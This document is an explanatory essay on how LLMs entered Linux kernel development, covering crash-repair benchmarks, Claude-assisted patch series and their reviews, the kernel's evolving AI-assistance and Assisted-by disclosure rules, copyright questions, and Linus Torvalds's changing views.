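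Researchers therefore work mostly with crashes, which are easy to detect. Their main source is syzbot, a Google service that runs the syzkaller fuzzer and tracks the bugs it finds. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), which introduces a test platform called RGym, counts more than 6,500 fixed and 1,500 open Linux bugs on syzbot. For many of them, syzbot has the crash report, a reproducer, the exact version of the code and, once developers have fixed the bug, their patch.

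In a typical experiment, an LLM receives the crash report and writes a patch. The platform applies the patch to the faulty kernel, compiles it and runs the reproducer. If the kernel no longer crashes, the patch passes. The check in `sensor_poll` would very probably pass too. A high pass rate therefore shows that an LLM is good at stopping crashes, but an unknown share of the passing patches may leave the underlying bug in place. Somebody who knows the subsystem has to read the patches to find out how many are correct.

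Greg Kroah-Hartman estimated that about two-thirds of an LLM's 60 fixes were right. His estimate is rough, but it is better evidence of correctness than a pass rate because a maintainer judged the fixes.

Some experiments also give the LLM a lot of help. The older platform kGym has an assisted mode, which gives the LLM the files that the developers' accepted patch changed, and an unassisted mode, which selects files by keyword search. For bugs like the one in the sensor driver, the assisted mode reveals part of the answer. If the two functions were in different files, the list of changed files would show that the repair belonged somewhere other than where the crash occurred, which the author of a band-aid fix fails to see.

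Each attempt is also slow. *kAgent* (2025), a paper on an LLM agent that repairs crashes found by fuzzers, reports that rebuilding the kernel and running the reproducer takes 30 to 60 minutes. An agent that needs ten attempts would spend five to ten hours just on building and testing. Agents for ordinary software can run a quick test after almost every edit, and much of their success depends on this.

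As with Sashiko's launch test, the LLM may have seen the developers' fixes during training. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) therefore proposes a live benchmark that keeps up with kernel changes instead of relying on a fixed set of old bugs.

*SoK* attributes the gap between kernel repair and ordinary repair more to the kernel's unwritten rules and the difficulty of checking patches than to any inability of LLMs to write the code. That seems right. If nobody can easily tell a real fix from one that only hides the symptom, writing patches faster mainly gives maintainers more patches that need an expert to read them.

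### Levin's hash-table patch

In a June 2025 talk, Sasha Levin disclosed that one of his patches in Linux 6.15 was written entirely by an LLM, including the explanation (Corbet, 2025, *Supporting kernel development with large language models*). Levin had reviewed and tested the patch.

The patch moved a hash table, a structure for looking things up quickly, from one of the kernel's programming interfaces to another. The old code gave the table's size as 128. The new interface takes the size as a power of two, so the LLM changed 128 to the exponent 7 (2⁷ = 128). It also removed a masking operation that was no longer needed. Levin considered the result correct and efficient. He said LLMs excelled at small, well-defined tasks like this but couldn't be asked to write a new device driver.

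The correctness of a change like this is clearly defined, because the table should behave as it did before. The reviewer can compare the old and new code line by line without working out what an undocumented driver was supposed to do. Levin's other example is similar. It is a script called git-resolve, which finds the full ID of a commit from an ambiguous or wrong one. A failure in the script would give somebody the wrong commit ID but wouldn't crash a machine. The LLM also wrote tests and documentation for it, which few of the kernel's helper scripts have, and kernel developers were using it daily.

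People learned only later that Levin had used an LLM to write the hash-table patch. A reader of Corbet's article was baffled that Levin had apparently not mentioned this when he posted the patch. Another replied that nobody discloses which editor they use, and that only the correctness of the patch matters. A third, excors, argued more convincingly that reviewers look for the mistakes that well-meaning people make, but an LLM may make others, such as calling a function that doesn't exist in code that otherwise looks professional and well documented. A reviewer who doesn't know about the LLM may not think to check for them.

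This hardly matters for a patch that changes how the code specifies a table's size. Still, LWN traced that summer's debate about LLMs in kernel development to Levin's talk, and the project later adopted the Assisted-by line for such cases.

### Documentation that nobody defended

In March 2026 a newcomer sent a large batch of machine-generated patches, presented as filling the gaps in the memory-management documentation. A few reviewers asked sharp questions and got no reply. Corbet, who handled the patches as documentation maintainer, wrote on social media that in the past, somebody who had produced so many pages would have made at least a minimal attempt to defend them.

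He described getting a patch accepted as partly an "are you serious?" test. Kernel developers worry that the author of a large contribution will disappear and leave them to maintain it. Corbet doubted that somebody who had submitted a pile of machine-generated code would be able to maintain it or care enough to try.

He didn't say whether the documentation was wrong, so the episode is little evidence of how well the LLM wrote. Documentation is in some ways harder to check than code, because a reviewer can't compile or run it and must compare each statement with what the kernel does. The newcomer should have made that comparison before posting, and only somebody who had made it could have answered the questions.

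A reply doesn't prove that a contributor understands the patch either. Another maintainer told Corbet about questioning whether the code a patch changed was even in the package, and getting back the kind of grovelling apology that LLMs produce when corrected. Corbet had heard of contributors who passed questions to an LLM and pasted in its answers, though he hadn't knowingly met one.

On 20 April, Hildenbrand (2026), in *[PATCH] docs/mm*, proposed a warning for the front page of the memory-management documentation. It asks new contributors to contact the maintainers early and says that maintainers will reject LLM-generated documentation "without further comment" if it comes from people unfamiliar with the details, because checking it "shifts the real work onto reviewers". At least eight other developers endorsed the patch, including Lorenzo Stoakes, Mike Rapoport and SeongJae Park.

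In the title of his patch, Hildenbrand says the developers are not looking for LLM-generated content, but the text is narrower. An expert could still use an LLM to write a page and check it. However, a maintainer who receives forty fluent pages from a stranger has to read some of them to tell how much the stranger knows.

### Van Riel's series for 1 GB pages

Rik van Riel, whom the memory-management developers already knew, posted 40 patches on 20 May 2026 as an RFC, a request for comments on unfinished work. van Riel (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 00/40] mm*, explains that some programs run faster with 1 GB memory pages, but that the kernel can seldom provide them unless an administrator has reserved memory in advance.

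The kernel normally manages memory in pages of 4 KB, and a 1 GB page needs 262,144 of them side by side. The kernel can move a program's data to make room, but it can't move much of its own, so one small kernel allocation can prevent a whole gigabyte from being used as a single page. Van Riel's patches divide memory into gigabyte-sized blocks. When the kernel needs memory for something it can't easily move, it tries to use a block already "tainted" by such data, to keep the other blocks free of it.

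Many of the patches listed Claude Opus 4.7 as having assisted. Together they added 6,131 lines and removed 915, mostly in the file that contains the page allocator, the code that hands out memory to the rest of the kernel. One of the allocator's central functions grew from about 20 lines to 604, and the patches included no tests.

Stoakes reviewed the series on 27 June and called it "completely unmergeable". He wanted the feature and called the idea exciting, but found the code so deeply nested that some lines did not fit on the page. He also thought the comments explained too much in too little space. He wrote that one commit message "may as well be written in Egyptian hieroglyphs". He had often seen LLMs restate code in English, which does not help readers understand why the code is there.

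He also found patches that seemed to undo or correct earlier patches in the same series. Van Riel explained that he had kept trying plausible ideas and patching them when they turned out to have subtle faults. Each band-aid adds a condition to deal with the latest failure, and after enough of them nobody can say what the function is supposed to do. Programmers worked this way long before LLMs, but they usually gave up well before a function reached 604 lines.

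Van Riel wrote that he already knew he had to redo the code completely and had wanted opinions on the design, for example on whether each gigabyte should have its own lists of free memory. He admitted that he hadn't made this clear. Stoakes answered that the introduction listed things still to do, including finding a better name for the blocks, but didn't mention rewriting the code. Van Riel had also marked only one of the 40 patches as not for merging, and had replied to other reviewers as though he meant to improve the rest. A second series of his, not labelled an RFC, had the same faults.

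Stoakes asked him never to send unfiltered LLM code to the list again, even as an RFC, and to link to it in a repository instead. Stoakes had spent a few hours of his weekend on what he called an extremely light review, and he thought a detailed one would take days.

Van Riel hadn't sent the series to Vlastimil Babka, who maintains the page allocator. Stoakes added him to the discussion, and on 29 June, 40 days after the series appeared, Babka asked the sort of question van Riel had been hoping for. He wanted to know how much longer the kernel would take if it had to search separate lists for every gigabyte instead of one list. Babka thought a prototype could help answer this, even a "vibe-coded" one, written by an LLM and not closely checked. But he agreed with Stoakes that a link to a repository would have been enough.

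The LLM's code may have had some value as an experiment. But van Riel sent it as 40 patches, so he got a code review he didn't need and waited more than five weeks for the maintainer's view of the design.

### Shutsemau's series for tracking guest memory

Kiryl Shutsemau of Meta, also an established kernel developer, used Claude for another large change to memory management. Shutsemau (2026), in *[PATCH v10 00/15] userfaultfd*, describes a way for the program running a virtual machine to find out which parts of the machine's memory are in use. The program can then move unused parts to slower storage and fetch them back if the virtual machine needs them.

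The series extends userfaultfd, a kernel feature that lets a program handle certain memory accesses itself. The new mode makes pages inaccessible while leaving their contents in memory. When the virtual machine touches one of these pages, the kernel restores access, and the managing program can later look up which pages were touched. Before moving the untouched pages, the program switches to a stricter mode in which the kernel reports every access and waits. Otherwise the virtual machine might start using a page while the program is removing it.

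When Shutsemau posted the second version on 8 May, Andrew Morton asked how he had used Claude. Shutsemau replied that he had begun by discussing the problem with it, which he called "rubber ducking on steroids", after the programmers' habit of explaining a problem to a rubber duck. With Claude, he worked out what to do and then how to do it. Claude carried out the plan, using his scripts to build the kernel and run it in a virtual machine. They also extended userfaultfd's existing tests, and by the end of this stage he had a working feature.

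Then he reviewed every patch, which he found the most time-consuming and draining part. He told Claude what to change, and when a request affected much of the series, he restarted the review. After about eight to ten rounds, he was willing to sign off on the patches. Finally, he ran them through Chris Mason's review prompts several times and dealt with the problems they identified.

Even so, he and Claude had missed things. In April, a reviewer of an early version pointed out that the new mode could fail to distinguish its own protected pages from pages that a program had made inaccessible by an ordinary request. Shutsemau replied that he hadn't considered this and must "miss some uffd lore" (uffd is short for userfaultfd). Two days later he had a reworked version that used an existing marker to tell them apart. The reviewer had supplied the kind of undocumented knowledge that Mason tries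 to record in his prompts.

While reviewing the series, Sashiko also found six older bugs in the surrounding code. Shutsemau first put the fixes at the front of his series, then moved them out when reviewers objected to mixing them with a new feature. Shutsemau, in *[PATCH 0/6] userfaultfd/pagemap*, credits Sashiko with reporting all six. One of them could make the kernel lose track of whether a program had changed a page.

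Morton held back the second version to wait for more review. By the tenth version, on 8 July, he was trying to combine the series with other work and had run into a conflict with a separate fix. Shutsemau resolved the conflict. Van Riel, meanwhile, had agreed to start again.

| | 1 GB pages (van Riel) | Guest memory tracking (Shutsemau) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 40 | 15 |
| Lines added | 6,131 | 2,511 |
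| Lines removed | 915 | 451 |
| New tests | None | 47 test cases |
| AI credited | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Position in summer 2026 | Author to redo the code | Tenth version, under preparation for merging |

### The tool or the author

Van Riel used the newer version of Claude and got the worse reception, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Neither does reputation, since Stoakes wrote that he respected van Riel a great deal and knew he was "(much, much) better than this".

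The two men differed most clearly in what they did before posting. Shutsemau settled on a plan, had tests to check the result and read everything repeatedly until he was willing to put his name to it. More than a third of the lines he added were tests. Van Riel posted code that he expected to throw away. Levin had also reviewed and tested his patch, while the newcomer wouldn't answer questions. In all four cases, the reception fairly closely matched the work the author had put in.

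But there is also evidence against the tool. Stoakes thought Johannes Weiner's patches in van Riel's series looked reasonable, and that the problems started where the credits to Claude began. He wrote that van Riel's code was substantially better wherever van Riel had written it by hand. Stoakes was partly guessing which code that was, which weakens an otherwise good comparison of one author's work on one project. When he came to a better patch, he assumed that van Riel had written more of it himself, and this makes the LLM look bad whatever it wrote.

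Stoakes doesn't let LLMs write code or comments for him, so he may have been quick to blame Claude. But Babka agreed with him that the LLM-generated code was so awful that nobody would have time to understand it. Shutsemau's account is perhaps stronger evidence, because he was pleased with the tool. If he had to go through the patches eight to ten times, Claude's first attempt was far from acceptable. He thought better instructions could reduce the number of rounds.

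The tasks differed too. Shutsemau was adding a mode to a feature that already had tests, while van Riel was changing how the kernel allocates all its memory, where problems may appear only after a machine has run a mixed load for days. An LLM that can run a good test after each change has a great advantage over one that must wait for a subtle failure. If the two men had swapped projects, Shutsemau's method would probably still have produced cleaner patches, but he might have needed many more than ten rounds.

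The kernel's guidance on generated content expects authors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Van Riel could discuss his design, but he conceded the objections to his code at once, and Stoakes doubted that anyone could be confident it was correct. Whether an author can defend a patch depends on how much code there is and how clear it is, and an LLM can easily produce more than even an expert can keep in mind. Shutsemau kept up by repeatedly reading the whole series.

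Maintainers can't see how often an author has read a patch, so they rely on trust. In late May Stoakes turned down a series of 15 patches from a contributor he didn't recognise. He called it "really suspicious" for a stranger to suddenly send so much work, and cited an AI's estimate of an 85–90% probability that the patches were AI-generated. That estimate is worth very little, since an LLM can't reliably recognise another LLM's code. He had also found the patches unmergeable for other reasons. His advice to start with discussions and smaller patches was more sensible, because it would let the contributor show some understanding before anyone had to read 15 patches.

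These cases support Torvalds's demand for competent people more than his statement in Mumbai that LLMs could not yet handle kernel-level fixes. By then Claude had written most of a substantial kernel feature under Shutsemau's direction, only a year after Levin had ruled out asking an LLM for a device driver. It is less clear that using Claude made Shutsemau faster, since he described the review as draining and didn't estimate how long the series would have taken him to write by hand.

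## The kernel's rules on AI assistance, and the refusal of a ban

Sasha Levin's first proposal for AI rules, in the summer of 2025, was written mostly for the AI tools themselves. He posted some guidelines along with configuration files for the kernel, because coding assistants follow instruction files they find in a project's repository. Vlastimil Babka called this "premature". *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that he feared developers would assume the files took care of everything if the project merged them before it had any rules for people. Lorenzo Stoakes also wanted an official policy first, and suggested discussing it at the Maintainers Summit in December.

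Some developers weren't sure the kernel should take generated patches at all. Al Viro, a longtime filesystem developer, called LLMs "a force multiplier" for people who had for years been sending machine-generated patches they didn't understand. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security, argued that a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown expected people to use LLMs whatever the project decided, and wanted to encourage them to be open about it. Levin thought the kernel already accepted generated patches on the same terms as any others, and that the only question was what more to ask for. No rule forbade them, so if the maintainers couldn't agree on anything, the people who wanted to use LLMs would get their way.

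They then had to decide where to put the disclosure. David Alan Gilbert proposed a Generated-by line, for LLMs and for older tools such as Coccinelle, which finds and rewrites patterns in C code. Levin tried Co-developed-by, which normally credits a human co-author, and David Hildenbrand suggested Assisted-by instead. Konstantin Ryabitsev preferred the cover letter, the email that introduces a patch series, where developers already disclosed their use of other tools. Jakub Kicinski thought the information mattered only during review, so keeping it in the permanent history was "just free advertising". The majority disagreed with Ryabitsev and Kicinski, but the project adopted their view fourteen months later.

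Nobody settled how much help an author had to disclose. Levin asked whether code completion, in which a tool suggests the rest of a line as the programmer types, counted. Steve Rostedt answered that "if AI creates any algorithm for you then it must be disclosed". The rule is sensible, but it leaves out a lot, such as generated commit messages and tests.

According to It's FOSS, the December summit agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document this, but not to enforce it. He had the text ready before the end of the month, and Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*. It was released with Linux 7.0 in April. Part of the original proposal survived in the README, which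 points to the document so AI tools can find the rules too.

### The provisions, and a sample footer

In Linux 7.1, the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* is about a page long. It requires all code to be compatible with GPL-2.0-only, meaning version 2 of the GNU General Public License and no later version. Under this licence, anyone who distributes a modified kernel must also offer the source code on the same terms.

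An AI tool must not add a Signed-off-by line. Contributors add this line to certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the patch must therefore review all the generated code, check the licensing, sign off in their own name and take full responsibility.

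The last provision was the Assisted-by line, which gave the name of the tool, the version of the model and any specialised analysis tools. Editors, compilers and Git didn't count. If an LLM had helped to write the correct fix for the invented sensor driver, the footer of the patch might have looked like this in April 2026:

```
Fixes: 3f9c1a7b2e4d ("sensor: poll readings in the background")
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle
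Signed-off-by: Ana Author <ana@example.org>
Reviewed-by: Rui Reviewer <rui@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Mia Maintainer <mia@example.org>
```

- **Fixes:** The first twelve characters of the faulty commit's ID, followed by its title. The people who look after older kernels use this to work out which versions need the repair.
- **Assisted-by:** Ana used Anthropic's Claude, with the model Claude 3 Opus, and also ran Coccinelle. The line doesn't show whether Claude found the bug, wrote the fix or only polished the explanation.
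- **Signed-off-by (Ana):** Ana agrees to the DCO and answers for the patch, including whatever Claude wrote.
- **Reviewed-by:** Rui has read the patch and considers it sound.
- **Signed-off-by (Mia):** Mia accepted the patch into her repository and passed it on. She doesn't claim to have written any of it.

By September 2026 the document also had a nine-step procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it, and report what it couldn't test. It helps the reporter judge whether the bug is a security issue, which has its own disclosure rule, but "the assistant must never send anything itself". The document requires a fix because, with rare exceptions, "an AI assistant able to find a bug is able to fix it". This is much more optimistic than what Torvalds had told his Mumbai audience in June. About a third of the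 fixes in Greg Kroah-Hartman's experiment were wrong, which suggests that the procedure relies heavily on its testing step.

### People who won't label their patches

While Levin's document was waiting to be merged, the developers were also discussing a second one, drafted by Dave Hansen, a kernel developer at Intel, about content generated with any kind of tool. In January 2026 Stoakes told Hansen that the kernel was receiving more and more "LLM slop". He objected to treating LLMs as just another tool, arguing that they had plainly done harm elsewhere and that the kernel wasn't immune.

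Torvalds called that position silly. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* quotes him saying there was no point in talking about slop in the documentation because "the AI slop people aren't going to document their patches as such". According to the copy of his message in Briefly's *Linus*, he said the documentation was for "good actors", and he didn't want it to take a side between the people who thought the sky was falling and those who expected a revolution.

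Torvalds was surely right that a stranger who pastes LLM output into an email won't stop to read a policy and disclose the LLM. This makes disclosure a poor warning of careless work. Suppose maintainers receive 100 AI-assisted patches, half from careful authors and half from careless ones. If 80% of the careful authors and 10% of the careless ones disclose the LLM, 45 patches will carry an Assisted-by line, 40 of them from careful authors. Of the 55 patches without the line, 45 will come from careless authors. A maintainer who saves the hardest scrutiny for labelled patches would mostly be scrutinizing patches from careful authors.

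But a rule that careless people ignore can still be useful to a maintainer who has to turn them away. Hildenbrand's warning on the memory-management pages won't stop anybody from generating forty pages of documentation, but it lets the maintainer reply with a link instead of an argument. Torvalds's point is a stronger argument against expecting the rules to reduce slop than against having them.

### How Assisted-by came and went

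On 1 July 2026, a little over six months after the Assisted-by rule was released, *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) proposed shortening the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's core filesystem code, was irritated that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies. He actually wanted no disclosure at all, because most people other than core contributors didn't bother with it.

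The next day another filesystem developer, Jeff Layton, proposed exactly that. He argued that not everyone followed the rule and that nobody could explain why the project was collecting the information. Kroah-Hartman objected that he could explain it. He didn't care about the model's name, but he wanted a "signal" that an LLM was involved so that he could review the patch accordingly. If contributors lied when he asked, he said, "that's on them". Laurent Pinchart similarly used the information to decide how to review a patch and how soon, but he didn't need a permanent line as long as the author told him in some readable form when sending the patch.

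Theodore Ts'o saw a practical problem with naming models, since some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public. Hildenbrand complained that he couldn't tell from the line how an author had used an LLM, or whether they had used one at all if the line was missing. Ryabitsev had been experimenting with a format that lists the uses, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, and found it easy to teach an AI tool to fill in the brackets. This would have been much more useful to a reviewer than a version number, because a reviewer who knows that an LLM wrote only the tests can concentrate on whether they test the right thing.

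Nobody had an answer on enforcement, so such a rule would mainly affect honest people. Babka pointed out that people can deny using AI, and that a maintainer never has definite proof, however obvious the signs. He thought this had probably already happened in memory management.

On 22 July Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, prepared Brauner's shorter version for merging. He was nervous about it because he didn't think a documentation maintainer should set this sort of policy. He asked the Technical Advisory Board, a group of developers elected to advise the Linux Foundation, whether it agreed, since the document had come from the board. He also asked whether the change would satisfy at least one maintainer who was deleting Assisted-by lines from patches before applying them. By September the shorter version was in the kernel documentation.

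At the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October, the maintainers decided to drop the Assisted-by requirement. Levin, who had written it, sent the patch to remove it the next day. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate had an Assisted-by line, and that the developers believed real use of AI was much higher. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and now supported the removal. By early November the published documentation no longer had the section on attribution, but it still had the ban on AI sign-offs and the list of human responsibilities.

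Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) has a misleading headline, because the maintainers still wanted to know how an author had made a patch. They wanted this information in the cover letter, as Ryabitsev had suggested in August 2025. The separate document on generated content did not change, and in July it still contained a request for authors to disclose their tools.

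A cover letter is enough for a reviewer deciding how to read a patch this week, but much less useful to somebody looking back in five years. Cook had come to support the Assisted-by line in 2025 because it would help people find every patch made with a particular tool, and Rostedt hoped it might reveal patterns in the bugs a tool introduced. Cover letters remain in the mailing-list archives, but somebody would have to match thousands of emails to commits to use them this way. Still, the project gave up fairly little, because Brauner's July version had already removed the names of the models, and nobody can learn much about a tool from a search that misses most of the relevant patches.

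### Who owns generated code

Developers have two worries about the copyright of LLM output. It may reproduce somebody else's code, which the kernel would have no right to include, or it may belong to nobody, in which case the kernel's licence wouldn't protect it.

Kernel developers have reason to take the first worry seriously. In 2003 SCO sued IBM, claiming that IBM had put Unix code into Linux, and the litigation went on for many years. The project adopted the DCO in response. In April 2026 Ts'o gave a more recent reason for concern, citing research in which people had extracted 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An LLM might similarly reproduce a paragraph from a published book about Linux, and somebody might paste it into the kernel's documentation.

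Ts'o thought the kernel could safely ignore this problem when LLMs only review code, because the reviews don't become part of the kernel. For documentation, he suggested asking the LLM to list what was missing and having a person write the new text. Stoakes replied that he opposed generated documentation anyway. Chris Mason said that the subsystem guides in his review prompts were mostly AI-generated, and that he expected reviewers to find mistakes in them.

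Levin's answer to the first worry was the Signed-off-by line. Under the Linux Foundation's guidance, developers should make sure that the tool's terms don't restrict its output and that the output doesn't include other people's copyrighted material. When Michal Hocko, a memory-management developer, asked how a maintainer was supposed to know this, Levin replied that the submitter vouches for it. Corbet pointed out that the submitter is usually no better placed to know. Ana can honestly say she didn't copy the sensor fix, but she doesn't know where Claude got it. The sign-off is useful for establishing who has to answer a complaint, but it doesn't make infringement less likely.

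The risk is negligible for a one-line fix, because there are few ways to write it and it contains hardly anything to protect. The risk is greater for a whole driver or a new algorithm, which is the kind of patch that LLMs were starting to write in 2026.

The second worry is about the licence. Ts'o, who stressed that he isn't a lawyer, said the European Commission's position was that nobody holds copyright in raw LLM output. Once a person has changed it and merged it into GPL code, the combined work could still be protected. In the United States, the Copyright Office lets people claim copyright in their own contributions to a partly generated work, but expects them to identify those contributions. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critic's blog post written soon after the Prague summit, concludes that without Assisted-by nobody will be able to tell the human and generated parts apart, so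 nobody could enforce the GPL on Linux in the US and companies could close off the code.

That goes too far, because people wrote most of the kernel before LLMs could write any of it, and a company that took the kernel private would be copying their code too. The Assisted-by tag never showed which lines of a patch came from an LLM, so it would have been poor evidence in court. The argument is stronger for a large, self-contained piece of generated code that somebody might copy on its own. The courts haven't settled any of this, as the post acknowledges.

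### The exchange of 14 July

On 14 July 2026, four weeks after his talk in Mumbai, Torvalds refused a ban outright in a discussion on the mailing list for the media subsystem, which covers cameras and television tuners. According to It's FOSS, the discussion was about a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit that supports free-software projects, and the anti-LLM sentiment that some developers saw in it. Pinchart raised the ethics of using LLMs in kernel development. Torvalds answered that the project wasn't there to fight social causes.

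In a passage Willison reproduces, Torvalds wrote that this was an area where he would "absolutely put my foot down as the top-level maintainer". He wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that anyone who had a problem with that could fork it or "just walk away." Forking a project means copying its code and developing it separately, which the GPL allows anyone to do. He considered AI clearly useful, conceded that this might not have been clear a year earlier, and said that anybody who still doubted it hadn't used AI.

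TechSpot's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics to fork Linux or walk away* quotes more of the message. Torvalds admitted AI could be a "somewhat painful tool" because it made work for maintainers and kept finding embarrassing bugs. He promised nobody would have to use it, but said he would "very loudly ignore" people who argued against others using it.

Most of the critics didn't dispute that LLMs are useful. In the argument over Sashiko, Pinchart had objected to making developers depend on closed models, which he regarded as a personal ethical choice. Ellie (2026), in *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets*, worried about generated code in the kernel itself. Ellie first wrote to LKML in May, at Kroah-Hartman's suggestion, and wrote again in June after reading a news report about AI coding agents and Linux firmware, the software that runs inside devices.

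In *AI in Linux* (2026), published nine days after Torvalds's message, the free-software developer Drew DeVault separates using LLMs to write code from using them to review it. He thinks Sashiko set off the debate. That makes sense, because developers who avoid LLMs in their own work can still get a review from one. Torvalds's promise not to force anybody to use LLMs covers what developers run on their own computers, but not the reviews they receive by email. If Morton had enforced his rule of March 2026, that promise would have been hard to keep at all in memory management.

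His suggestion to fork the kernel would also be hard to carry out. Maintainers of a fork without AI-assisted code would have to sort through the kernel's roughly 85,000 changes a year, reject those made with an LLM, and rewrite any security fixes among them. Even in July, they would have missed every patch whose author hadn't disclosed using an LLM, and since the autumn they can no longer rely on the commits to identify LLM use. Walking away is more realistic, but it isn't easy for developers whose employers pay them to work on Linux.

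Pinchart tried again in October, when Levin's patch to remove Assisted-by was discussed. OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026) reports that he accepted that some people would always cheat, but argued that the community should still state what it expects and what is acceptable. Torvalds treated this as a call for bans. He replied that, by the same logic, the project could forbid compilers and make people write assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions, to prove they understood their programs. Or it could forbid text editors, so that only people who never made a typing mistake could write commit messages. He said he simply expected developers to understand what they were doing.

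Torvalds's comparison with compilers is weaker than he made it sound. A compiler translates source code by fixed rules, and kernel developers review and maintain that source, rarely the compiled output. An LLM's output is itself source code that somebody has to read, so van Riel's 604-line function burdened reviewers in a way that compiler output does not. But Torvalds's demand that people understand their work covers that case, and Pinchart has little reason to object to it.

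### Projects that do ban it

QEMU, a program many kernel developers use to run virtual machines, essentially bans LLM-generated contributions. Its reason is that contributors can't honestly certify the origin of generated code under the DCO while the code's legal status is unclear. The kernel uses the same certificate but lets the submitter take that risk.

It's FOSS contrasts the kernel's policy with those of Gentoo and NetBSD. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, bans AI-generated contributions, citing copyright, code quality and the ethics of the AI industry. NetBSD, another operating system, presumes that generated code is tainted, and its developers need written approval from the project's leadership to commit any.

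System76, a company that sells Linux computers, bans AI-generated content in COSMIC, its desktop environment, which provides the windows, panels and settings. A company is much better placed to impose a ban than the kernel project because it employs many of the people who write the code and can set rules for how they work. Kernel developers work for hundreds of different companies, some of which are pressing them to use AI, and Torvalds can't tell those companies what to install.

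A kernel ban would also need a definition of AI. In a remark that LWN quoted, Ts'o pointed out that developers have used neural networks since at least 2018 to find fixes that belong in older, long-supported kernels. If a distribution banned everything ever built with help from AI, he wrote, it would have to go back to the kernel in Debian 8, which came out in 2015. A ban like QEMU's avoids this because it covers only code that an LLM wrote, but maintainers would still face Babka's problem of proving that an LLM wrote it.

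## Torvalds's own kernel work with AI, and how his view changed

A couple of years before July 2026, Torvalds was mostly making fun of AI. That July, he wrote that anybody who still doubted it hadn't used it. His own known experience with it at that point came from hobby programs. Within three months, he had used it to track down a bug in a graphics driver and to write an experimental version of the kernel's file-reading code.

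### From "90 percent marketing" to a guitar pedal

In December 2023, at the Open Source Summit Japan, Dirk Hohndel asked Torvalds whether he would ever see AI-written code submitted to the kernel. Torvalds said yes and guessed it was already happening on a small scale. According to It's FOSS, hallucinated code didn't worry him much because "we're doing just fine at making mistakes on our own". In April 2024, in Seattle, he joked that an AI model might replace him and suggested waiting ten years before drawing conclusions.

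In his best-known remark from this period, made in Vienna in October 2024, Torvalds called the AI industry "90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality". He was talking about the industry more than the technology. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug* adds that he found AI interesting and thought it would probably change the world. He meant to ignore most of it until the hype died down, and guessed that real uses might appear in five years, but he was using it on the kernel in less than two.

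At the summit's Korean edition in November 2025, he was "fairly positive" about vibe coding, but only for people learning to program and not for anything that mattered. He compared it to typing in programs from computer magazines, which he had done as a child.

Over the holidays that followed, he wrote AudioNoise, an audio effects program that grew out of a guitar pedal he was building. He wrote much of it himself, mostly in C, but had Google's AI coding tool Antigravity write a Python program to display the sound. King of Computer Media's *Even the Father of Linux gives it a thumbs-up!* (2026) quotes him as saying that he began the Python program in his usual way, by searching Google and copying what he found, and then had Antigravity do the work instead.

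The pedal also had a small screen, and the interface he had written for it in C looked to him like something from the 1980s. He asked an AI tool for a modern one, and the first result was "horrendous". He then gave it his C version, which he said did everything the right way and was just ugly. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026) reproduces the story from ZDNet's report of his October talk in Prague. The second request was much better than the first because it included a working program that defined what each control was for.

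None of this could hurt anybody. If the display for a guitar effect is wrong, one person sees a strange picture.

Torvalds's view of AI's mistakes seems to have changed much less than his view of its usefulness. In July 2026 he told people who point out AI's faults to take a good look in the mirror, since human intelligence isn't all that impressive either. He had told Hohndel nearly the same thing in 2023. He also still disliked the hype. In Minneapolis in May 2026, he said it made him angry to hear people say that AI had written 99% of a project's code, because they never gave compilers that kind of credit.

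### A black screen and a rounding error

In August 2026 Torvalds's computer wouldn't show a login screen. Its 16 GiB Intel Battlemage graphics card uses the kernel's Xe driver. GDM, the program that runs the login screen, started the compositor, which draws the desktop. The compositor failed the first time it sent work to the card, so GDM kept restarting it and the screen stayed black.

The card can compress the data in its memory, and it stores information about the compression in a reserved area near the top of that memory. The driver has to know where this area begins, because it hands out everything below that point to programs. A function called `get_flat_ccs_offset()` reads the starting address from the hardware, converts it, and rounds it to a multiple of 128 KiB:

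```c
offset = round_up(offset, SZ_128K);
```

`round_up()` raises a number to the next multiple of the given size, and `round_down()` lowers it to the previous one. With multiples of 100, `round_up()` turns 1,950 into 2,000 and `round_down()` turns it into 1,900. A number that is already a multiple stays the same.

King of Computer Media reports that the reserved area on Torvalds's card began at the address 0x3fafff800. This is 2 KiB below the 16,304 MiB mark, which is a multiple of 128 KiB.

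| | Address | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True start of the reserved area | 0x3fafff800 | |
| After `round_up()` | 0x3fb000000 | The driver hands out 2 KiB that belong to the compression hardware |
| After `round_down()` | 0x3fafe0000 | 126 KiB of usable memory stay empty |

Rounding down wastes less than a thousandth of one percent of the card's memory. King of Computer Media puts the loss at exactly one page, which would fit a 4 KiB boundary better than a 128 KiB one, but either loss is negligible. Rounding up overstates the usable memory by 2 KiB, which stops the computer from showing a desktop.

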